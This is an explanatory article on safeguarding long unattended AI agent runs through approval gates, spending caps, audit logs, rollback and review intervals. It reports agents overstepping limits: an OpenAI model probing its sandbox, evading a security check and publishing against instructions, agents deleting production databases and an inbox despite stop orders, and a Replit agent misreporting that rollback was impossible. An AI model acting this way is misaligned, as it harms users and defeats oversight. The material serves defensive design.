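# Unattended AI agents: approval gates, spending caps, logs and rollback on long runs

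## What an unattended run is and which controls apply to it

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to read. An agent runs commands on a computer, edits files, calls online services and sends messages, then uses the results to choose its next step. Each use of a tool is called an action, or tool call, and a run is everything the agent does on one assignment. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and the companies that build the models now describe runs lasting many hours or days.

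Few people watch a run of that length from start to finish. If the agent deletes the wrong records overnight, the person who assigned the work finds out in the morning, and by then the agent may have spent several more hours building on the mistake. People who run agents unattended rely on four controls: approval gates, spending caps, logs and rollback.

### Unattended and autonomous

A run, or part of one, is unattended when nobody is watching it or available to answer. This is different from autonomy, which concerns who makes the decisions, though people often say "autonomous" when they mean "unattended". If a programmer lets an agent choose its own approach while she reads along, ready to stop it, the agent is highly autonomous but the run is attended. An agent that copies invoices from one folder to another overnight, under exact instructions, decides almost nothing, but its run is unattended,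 and if the instructions name the wrong folder, nobody will notice before morning. A run can also change status partway through, when the programmer goes to bed or when she picks up her phone and can reply again.

An agent's sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. An agent can disobey an instruction to stay out of the customer database, but it can't reach the database from a sandbox that has no network route to it. The four controls apply to the actions the sandbox allows.

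### When each control acts

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person or a system permits it. The system may be an automatic reviewer, a separate model that permits or refuses actions in a person's place. Without such a reviewer, a gate on an unattended run amounts to a stop, because nobody is available to approve the action.

Spending caps act during the run. A cap is an enforced limit on how much model usage, computing time or money the run may consume. An alert is weaker because it doesn't stop the run. If the budget runs out at midnight and nobody reads the alert until eight, the agent can keep spending all night. Caps also limit only the amount used, so they won't stop an agent from wrecking a database if doing so costs a few cents.

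Logs and rollback are used after the agent has acted. An audit log is a record of actions and approvals that the agent cannot alter. It prevents nothing by itself, but it lets people reconstruct what happened. If a person or program reads it while the agent is still working, it can also shorten the detection delay, the time between a mistake and its discovery. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. It needs a snapshot, a saved copy of that state, so someone has to set it up in advance.

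Some effects cannot be rolled back but can sometimes be repaired through compensation, a new action that repairs the effects of an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction. An action is irreversible when neither rollback nor compensation can adequately deal with its effects. Whether an action is irreversible depends on its content as much as its type. For example, a follow-up email can correct a wrong delivery date but cannot undo the disclosure of one customer's address to another.

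### How long agents work between human inputs

Much of the public evidence on run length comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sources. The first was Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. The second was Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The researchers sampled 998,481 API actions across thousands of customers, but they saw each action by itself and could not piece the runs together.

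Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed during the study. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects that two things contributed to the fall: the user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

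Turn length rose smoothly across several model releases. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and ambition lengthened the turns, since better models alone should have produced jumps. That seems plausible, but turn length is a rough measure of how much freedom users give a model, because a faster model shortens turns even when that freedom stays the same.

Users also changed how they supervised. Those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them switched on full auto-approval, under which no action waits for consent, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over the same kind of span, interruptions went up too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers vet each action beforehand and so rarely need to cut in, while veterans let the agent work and step in when something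 goes wrong. (Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the shift may simply be people getting round to changing the settings.)

This is autonomy under supervision, so it offers little reassurance about unattended overnight runs. An experienced user who turns off the approval gate and watches the agent instead has replaced one safeguard with another. If she leaves the same settings on when she goes to bed, the run has neither an approval gate nor anyone watching it.

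Claude itself labelled the sampled API actions. By its labels, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% had some human involvement. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

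These numbers cover only one provider, and a model, Claude, produced the labels. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, though they checked the labels against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the reported share with human involvement is an upper bound. The researchers could not tell real financial trades from simulated ones. Because they sampled actions, a coding agent that edits the same file hundreds of times counts far more than an agent that sends three letters, which probably lowers the share of irreversible actions.

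Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) gives newer figures for the number of actions, based on about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100, and a typical session had about four such exchanges. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the plans. When Claude also did most of the planning, each prompt led to about 16 actions. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and hopes to measure later. Most unattended runs probably fall into that category, so there is no good public figure for how long they typically last.

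Developers have described individual cases of long unattended work. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts Anthropic's statement from late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours to build a workplace chat application similar to Slack. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods, with actions that may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". OpenAI had paused internal access to the model after it took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not caught, and later restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Both accounts come from the developers, and neither shows how common such runs are. OpenAI says that actions may take weeks but does not report a particular run of that length.

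### What METR's time horizon measures

Readers who have seen far larger numbers for "how long AI can work" have probably met the time horizon of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR fits a curve that predicts success from the human time, in essence

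$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. A task with *t* equal to *h* gives even odds.

The formula does not include the agent's own running time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A task at a sixteen-hour horizon may therefore take an agent only a few hours. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a modest horizon can still run all night on a queue of small jobs.

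As of August 2026, the newest entry on that page was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) puts it at sixteen hours. METR added a warning to the chart the same day: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already imprecise, at 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence of its upper limit.

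The human times used in the measurement are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times, as large as the ordinary spread between people, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling rate barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single value.

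METR has since changed the tasks it uses to measure models, and the sixteen-hour figure comes from the older set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new round of evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the updated plot adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models still did worse where success depends on judgment.

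The 50% success rate is a more awkward problem for someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, because nobody will be watching to catch failures and start again. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the horizon of Mythos Preview shrinks to about four hours at 80% success. He also cites internal figures from Google and OpenAI, where agents reached 80% only on tasks of around nine and 16 minutes respectively. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times testers who are new to each task, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work.

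Nobody has a figure for the time horizon at 99% reliability. METR (2026) estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also quotes METR's admission that very few of its existing tasks are "punishing", meaning that a mistake does serious harm. Emailing the wrong customers is that kind of mistake, so even a long time horizon gives little assurance that an agent will avoid it.

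### One night, 1,000 actions

In an invented example, an engineer at a company that sells software by subscription gives an agent one assignment at ten in the evening and goes home. The agent is to restructure the company's code repository, change the customer database to match the new code, email the 200 customers affected by the change, and rent cloud machines to test the result. Nobody looks at its work until morning, by which time it has run for eight hours and taken 1,000 actions, a little over two a minute, including 200 emails sent one at a time.

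This run is unusual by the standards of Anthropic's data, with a hundred times as many actions as the average prompt triggers. A random 1,000 actions from the API sample would include about eight that looked irreversible, whereas this run has 200 from emails alone.

The engineer's options the next morning also differ for each part of the assignment. If the code is broken, she can return to last night's version because the company keeps its code in git, which stores earlier versions. She can restore the database only if someone took a snapshot before the agent started. She can't take back the emails, which are already in 200 inboxes. An approval gate before the first email would have held them back, but if she was the only person who could approve them, it would also have delayed notices her customers needed. The rented machines are still running, and the company is still paying for them,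 unless the agent shut them down or a spending cap cut them off.

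## How risk grows with the length of a run

The engineer's overnight run takes 1,000 actions before anyone looks at the result. A 25-minute job at the same pace would take about 50, and she could check them before going home. The longer run is riskier partly because each additional action is another chance for a mistake. The rest of the added risk comes from how long mistakes stay hidden and from what happens to an agent's instructions over hundreds of steps.

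### More actions, more chances of error

Suppose every action has the same probability *p* of being a serious error, whatever happened before it. The agent gets one action right with probability 1 − *p*, two in a row with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The chance of at least one serious error in *n* actions is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.1% (an invented figure), the risk is about 5% over 50 actions and 63% over 1,000. Doubling the length of a short run nearly doubles the risk. On long runs the risk grows more slowly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but the expected number of errors still grows in proportion to *n*, so at 1,000 actions a night the engineer should expect one serious error a night on average.

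Bringing the risk of a serious error in a 1,000-action run down to 5% would take an agent that makes one such error in about 19,500 actions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to a chosen level. For a model that gets 99% of its steps right, that chance falls to 50% after 69 steps. For one that gets 99.9% right, it takes 693 steps. The improvement would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model run ten times as long with the same chance of success.

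The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Real agents violate both assumptions. For example, if the agent puts a wrong price into its email template, all 200 emails are wrong. The expected number of errors is still *np*, but they fall on fewer nights, with more errors on each bad night. The formula therefore overstates how often something goes wrong and doesn't show how severe a failure can be.

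An agent can lower the risk by correcting its own errors, for example by running the company's tests, seeing one fail and fixing the code. The probability *p* should therefore count only the errors it doesn't fix. If it fixes nine out of ten, the risk over 1,000 actions falls from 63% to about 10%. Self-correction helps much more with code than with email, because once an email is sent it is too late to fix a mistake in it.

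A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the model's earlier turns. The more they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better, but not the errors in it.

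Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. But as the paper acknowledges, adding up numbers is very different from restructuring a code repository. An agent's mistakes also end up in files, where the agent may read them hours later and take them for correct.

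### Whether the risk per step stays constant

METR's time horizons can be used to test the constant-risk assumption on more realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data roughly fit a constant hazard, which means a fixed chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. Under this model, an agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a human one day has a 25% chance of completing one that would take two days.

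Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a ratio of about a quarter, which is close enough to the predicted third given the noise. Ord read the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

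He changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *t* is again the human time for the task and *s* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Agents would then do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, but the tasks they could complete with high reliability would be shorter than it predicts. With a *k* of 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as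 long. This disagreement led Ord to call such horizons "deeply uncertain".

It is tempting to conclude that an agent which has survived the first few hours is past the worst. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows why the curves can't support that. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Among long tasks, agents fail most of the hard ones and the remaining successes come from the easy ones, so the overall curve flattens as if the risk were falling, even if it stays constant or rises within every single task. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.)

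Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the risk of failure changes as a run goes on. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as it is to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If it does better on the two one-hour attempts, the second hour of the long task must be riskier than the first. Zhao applied this idea to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, comparisons between runs from different batches suggested that the risk rises.

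This is a single-author preprint, and its result is fragile. In METR's newer release, only three of the five strong models with enough data showed the same pattern. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human times METR had estimated rather than measured, the pattern disappeared for all ten strong models. The method also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, but longer tasks may be harder for agents than their human times suggest. Settling the question would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

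A constant *p* is therefore a reasonable baseline, and plans for a long run shouldn't assume that the agent will become safer as it continues. METR's data can't supply the value of *p* because they record whether an agent completed a task, so an agent that gives up harmlessly counts as a failure, just like one that corrupts a database.

### Mistakes found late

If a mistake is equally likely at any moment and the only review comes at the end, the mistake goes unnoticed for an average of half the run. For the engineer that means four hours, in which the agent takes about 500 more actions, some of which will depend on the mistake. Suppose the agent misunderstands a column in the customer database at eleven and keeps writing code based on that misunderstanding until six. In the morning the engineer has to find the original error and then work out which of the night's changes depend on it.

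If an error goes unnoticed for long enough, every saved snapshot may contain it. Operators of supercomputers have dealt with this for years, because a flipped bit in memory can corrupt a calculation long before anyone notices. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) point out that the latest snapshot (a "checkpoint" in this literature) may already contain the error, so operators need to keep several. Storage limits how many they can keep, and if the error is older than the oldest snapshot, the job has to restart from scratch, which the paper calls an irrecoverable failure. For example, if a system takes a snapshot every hour and keeps the last four, a mistake made at 11 p.m. and discovered at 6 a.m. can't be undone, because all four snapshots were taken after it.

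How long an agent's mistake continues depends on both how long it takes to detect and how long it then takes to stop the agent. During a training run at OpenAI in September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

### How often to review a run

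Reviewing an agent's work more often catches mistakes sooner but takes more time. So there is a best interval between reviews, at least for mistakes that someone can fix by redoing the work.

Let *T* be the hours of work between reviews, *c* the time one review takes and *λ* the number of serious errors per hour. Each hour of work then carries *c*/*T* hours of reviewing. It also brings *λ* errors on average. If errors come to light only at a review, the safe response is to return to the last state that passed and redo everything since, which costs *T* hours per error. The overhead for each hour of useful work is therefore

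$$\text{overhead}(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \lambda T$$

Short intervals make the reviewing term large, and long ones make the redoing term large. The derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *λ*, is zero when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

and at that point the two costs are equal. Say a review takes six minutes (0.1 hours) and the agent makes one serious error every ten hours (0.1 per hour). The best interval is one hour. The engineer spends 10% on reviews and 10% on redone work, for an overhead of 20%. Leaving it all until morning is far worse. If the whole job has to pass review before it counts, and redone work can go wrong too, eight hours of useful work take about 9.7 hours on average with hourly reviews and about 18 with a single review at the end.

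*A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, derives the same square root for supercomputers, where *c* covers both checking the state and saving it. The more famous formula in computing, √(2*c*/*λ*), comes from Young's 1974 paper *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, on how often to save a job that might crash. It includes the extra 2 because Young assumed that people notice a failure at once. A crash happens halfway through an interval on average and so loses *T*/2 of work, whereas a hidden error loses the full *T*. Young's example was a computer that took 15 seconds to save its state and failed every 14.7 hours, which gave an interval of 21 minutes. For the engineer's run, his formula would give 85 minutes, which is too long for mistakes that stay hidden until somebody looks.

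The best interval between reviews does not depend on the length of the run, so a longer run needs more reviews at the same interval. The interval should lengthen only if the agent improves, and shorten only if it gets worse or reviews take less time. It grows with the square root of the average time between errors, so an agent that makes a quarter of the errors can go only twice as long between reviews. With six-minute reviews, eight hours becomes the best interval only when the agent makes one serious error in 640 hours. If an hour of the engineer's time is worth ten hours of the agent's, *c* rises to the equivalent of one hour and the best interval to a little over three hours, which is still too short to leave the agent unreviewed overnight.

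Nobody will know *λ* precisely, but a rough estimate will do. In the example, reviewing every half hour or every two hours raises the overhead only from 20% to 25%. It matters more if the risk changes during the run. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that reviews should get further apart if failures become rarer as a job goes on. By the same reasoning, reviews should get closer together if the risk rises, so the dispute over METR's data affects how to space them.

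The formula also assumes that a review catches every error. Real checks miss some errors and raise false alarms, and a missed error is saved in the next snapshot, which is then treated as good. The survey finds that imperfect checks are still worth having. When saving takes much less time than checking, as it usually does for an agent's files, Aupy and colleagues suggest taking several snapshots for every review. An error then need not mean losing all the work since the last review, provided the engineer can tell which snapshot is the last good one.

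None of this works for irreversible harm. The derivation treats an error as lost time, and lost time grows with *T*. Suppose instead that each error also does permanent damage worth *D* hours. The overhead becomes

$$\frac{c}{T} + \lambda T + \lambda D$$

The new term doesn't contain *T*, so it drops out of the derivative, and the best interval stays at one hour however large *D* is. A review at midnight can stop the agent from sending the rest of a faulty batch of emails, but it can't recall the ones sent at 11:55. Only a control that comes before the action, such as an approval gate, reduces that part of the cost.

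### Instructions fade

An agent works from its context, the text that contains its assignment, its earlier steps and the result of each action. An instruction given at ten in the evening doesn't change overnight, but by four in the morning hundreds of pages of other material may follow it.

*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes the problem for agents that steer a robot arm. By the time the arm gets near an obstacle, the context has grown to tens of thousands of tokens (roughly, pieces of words), and the rule about avoiding the obstacle is near the beginning. A stronger model did not remove the problem. The paper's solution was to store the obstacle's position outside the conversation and have separate tools check the route before the arm moved.

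Prohibitions seem to weaken most as a run gets longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models keep following instructions to do something but gradually stop following instructions not to do something. A model that must end every message with a certain line sees examples in its own past messages, whereas a ban on bullet points leaves no examples and has to compete for the model's attention with everything written since. The paper suggests that the missing examples explain only part of the difference. The pattern is a problem for unattended runs because many of their most important rules are prohibitions, such as "don't touch the billing records".

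On a long run, the instruction may disappear altogether. When the context gets too long, the software around the agent pauses it, has a model write a summary, and lets the agent continue from that. This process, called compaction, is now routine and often happens well before the context is full, according to *Slipstream* (2026). The summary tends to focus on the work done, so it can easily omit a rule that hasn't come up for hours. *Governance Decay* (2026), which tested seven model families and four compaction methods, describes agents that reliably refused a forbidden action while the rule was in the context but carried it out after a summary omitted the rule.

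Lost memory also makes runs longer. In one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), mismatched settings caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, and the agents continued with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Repeating work on code wastes time and money, but an agent that forgets it has already emailed customers may email them again.

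### Persistence and OpenAI's July 2026 report

OpenAI's report on its long-running internal model describes persistence as another source of risk. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case it tried for an hour until it found a weakness, then published its results on a public site against its instructions. In another case it deliberately worked around a security check that had blocked it, and explained this in its own comments. OpenAI concludes that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

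The persistence comes from the model, and shortening the run doesn't remove it, but a long run gives the model more time to act on it. If the engineer had been watching, she would have had most of an hour to notice that the agent was trying to get out.

After OpenAI paused access, it turned the failures into new tests and found that its models were worse at retaining instructions over long runs. Training specifically to fix this weakness produced a model that followed its instructions for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the whole run for signs that the agent is getting round a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to let the work continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting what the agent had done in a long session.

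To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives no counts, so it is unclear how many "considerably more" means. The replays reconstructed the original environments imperfectly, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour again. They also covered failures the company already knew about, so they are weak evidence about new ones. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no harm only because it timed out before it ran, and a machine that responds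 faster might run it.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and for its openness, but does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer. If a model is inclined to get round its restrictions, he argues, catching each attempt leaves the inclination in place while the model gets better at evading them. Training the model to remember instructions addresses part of the cause, but forgetting doesn't explain why the model evaded a block it knew about. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, still lists wider monitoring of the models' written reasoning among its new safeguards, alongside more alignment research.

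### Length and permissions

The length of a run may deserve less attention than what the agent is able to do. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that an agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, traces the failure to the agent's access to live systems. No review interval is short enough to prevent a deletion that fast, and a five-minute run with the same access could have ended the same way.

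An agent's permissions determine how much damage one action can do, regardless of the run's length. A longer run gives the agent more chances to take a damaging action and leaves more time for the damage to go unnoticed. If a damaging error causes a loss *D* and has probability *p* at each action, the expected loss over a run of *n* actions is roughly *npD*, so restricting permissions (which lowers *D*) and shortening the run (which lowers *n*) both reduce it.

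Restricting permissions is usually the better place to start, because it can nearly eliminate the loss from a whole class of errors. But an agent needs some dangerous permissions to do its job. If an engineer removes its access to email, for example, her customers won't get their notices. If she keeps the access and each email has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error is about 1% over ten emails and 18% over 200.

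## Approval gates: pausing a run until a person decides

If the engineer lets the agent keep its access to email, she can still add an approval gate so that a person reviews each message before it goes out. The agent can propose a message, but the software around the agent won't send it until that person approves.

A sandbox sets which actions are possible for the whole run, whereas an approval gate leaves the decision to a person when the action comes up. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has both. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox determines what Codex can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask. On a user's own computer, Codex can normally edit files in its working folder but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. A user can also turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox, in which case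 Codex can do only what the sandbox allows.

An alert notifies someone of an action without pausing it. A prompt instruction such as "ask me before you send anything" is easier to mistake for a gate, because when it works, the agent does stop and ask. But it works only while the instruction stays in the model's context and the model follows it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, relied on an instruction to make OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, wait for her approval before acting on her email. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, and by her account the summary lost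 the instruction.

Yue's agent started deleting her emails. Her screenshot shows that she asked it at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and had told it to stop three times by 6:03, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were lost, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Yue's own diagnosis is that compaction caused the deletions, and this fits the laboratory results on lost rules in *Governance Decay*.

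Compaction could not have removed a gate, because the check would have been in the software that runs the delete command. The agent could not have ignored the gate the way it ignored her messages telling it to stop, which were also just text in its context.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on programming such checks, makes the same point with an older case. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The customer, SaaStr, had repeatedly told the agent to freeze the code, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze, and the agent's credentials let it change the live database.

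### How a gate works, step by step

Suppose the engineer's agent has drafted its 200 emails by one in the morning and tries to send them. The software that runs its tool calls checks the request against a list of rules and finds that sending email needs approval. Ordinary code should do this check. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against leaving it to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because a malicious web page could persuade the model that an action is low-risk.

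Where the software intercepts the action also matters. The permission prompts in a coding tool cover only the tool calls that pass through it. In UT Austin's example, a grading program contacts the university's course system directly, so no permission rule applies to the request. The engineer would do better to put her gate in front of the mail service, because every email has to pass through it, whatever script sends it.

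Next the software saves the state of the run, since the answer may take hours. In one arrangement that AWS describes, the workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the request to a reviewer and returns the token with the decision, and the workflow resumes where it stopped. A program that keeps running while it waits may be shut down before the decision arrives. On one AWS service, a session that blocks while it waits can stop responding to health checks, and the service ends it after 15 minutes.

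The reviewer then needs to see exactly what will happen. For the emails, that means the text, the 200 addresses and the sending time. Real prompts often show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of file damage by agents, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set every action to be approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them enough (some reports fall under both). Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything.

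Reviewers can also have too much to read. AWS wants them to see the agent's reasoning, its sources and the likely consequences. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, recommends a short request that makes the risk clear. It also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. A short request that links to the other details would satisfy both organizations. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands, including their side effects.

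Once the reviewer approves the request, the software checks whether anything relevant has changed since it was made. A customer may have closed her account, or the agent may have edited the email template. If so, the approval no longer applies, and the software should stop and prepare a new request. If nothing has changed, it sends the emails.

Finally, it records who approved the action, what it sent and what the mail service returned. UT Austin recommends checking this record against the outside system, because the agent's own report isn't evidence. After the Replit deletion, for example, the agent said rollback was impossible, but a restore worked.

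### Why approval must cover an exact action

Approving a goal gives the agent much more authority than approving an action. If an engineer approves "notify the affected customers", the agent still has to decide who is affected and what to tell them, and it does so without her reviewing either choice.

UT Austin's solution is to attach the approval to a digest of the request, a short fingerprint computed from its text. In practice, changing even one character produces a different digest. The approval contains the digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a number that works only once. If the agent corrects a price after the engineer has approved the request, the digests no longer match and the software blocks the request. The expiry time, 15 minutes in the lecture's example, prevents the agent from using tonight's approval next week. The 15 minutes start when she approves, so the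 time the request has spent waiting since one in the morning doesn't count. The single-use number prevents the agent from sending the same batch twice on one approval.

Without a link between the approval and the action it covers, a person can approve one action and the software can execute another. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work by Wang on this problem, which is called approval laundering.

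Standing approvals give up some of this protection by letting a user permit every future action of a certain pattern with one click. AWS accepts them for routine work if each covers a specific command or resource and can be revoked, but advises against wildcards, which cover everything of a given type. Wildcards still seem to be popular. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. For 5%, the rule allowed any command, and another 43% had rules allowing any Python script or similar, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

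Writing permission rules in advance may also protect people less than deciding on each action as it comes up. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared the two in an experiment. Among the first 94 participants analysed, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task called for) than those who decided case by case. The groups were small, with only 16 people writing rules, and the 95% confidence interval is about 10 to 40 points.

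### When nobody answers

An approval gate needs a rule for when nobody responds, for example because the engineer is asleep. The simplest rule is to refuse the action. AWS recommends setting a time limit, then trying to reach a second reviewer, and finally, in most cases, blocking the action. IMDA also suggests denying by default when supervisors can't be reached. In Codex, if an automatic review times out, the action doesn't run.

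A refusal may not stop the action, though, because agents are built to look for another way when something fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means in that case. If the gate covers one email tool and the agent can write a script that contacts the mail service directly, the agent can still send the email after the engineer refuses. This is another reason to put the gate in front of the service. UT Austin also recommends that a blocked action leave a short record for the person who returns, covering why it stopped, the state of the system at the time, and what the agent would propose next.

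The run can also wait. Waiting is safe, but here it delays the work by seven hours, during which the rented cloud machines may sit idle and still cost money.

On an overnight run, it is often better to queue the approval request and let the agent work on something else. The agent can restructure code while the emails wait as drafts, because the code doesn't depend on them. The database change is harder to postpone because much of the later code depends on it. The agent could make the change on a copy and build on that, but if the engineer rejects the change in the morning, everything built on it must be discarded too.

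Silence does not count as permission in any of these arrangements. But blocking an action can also do harm. If shutting down the rented machines needs approval and nobody answers, they run until morning. It makes little sense to require approval for an action that mainly limits a loss.

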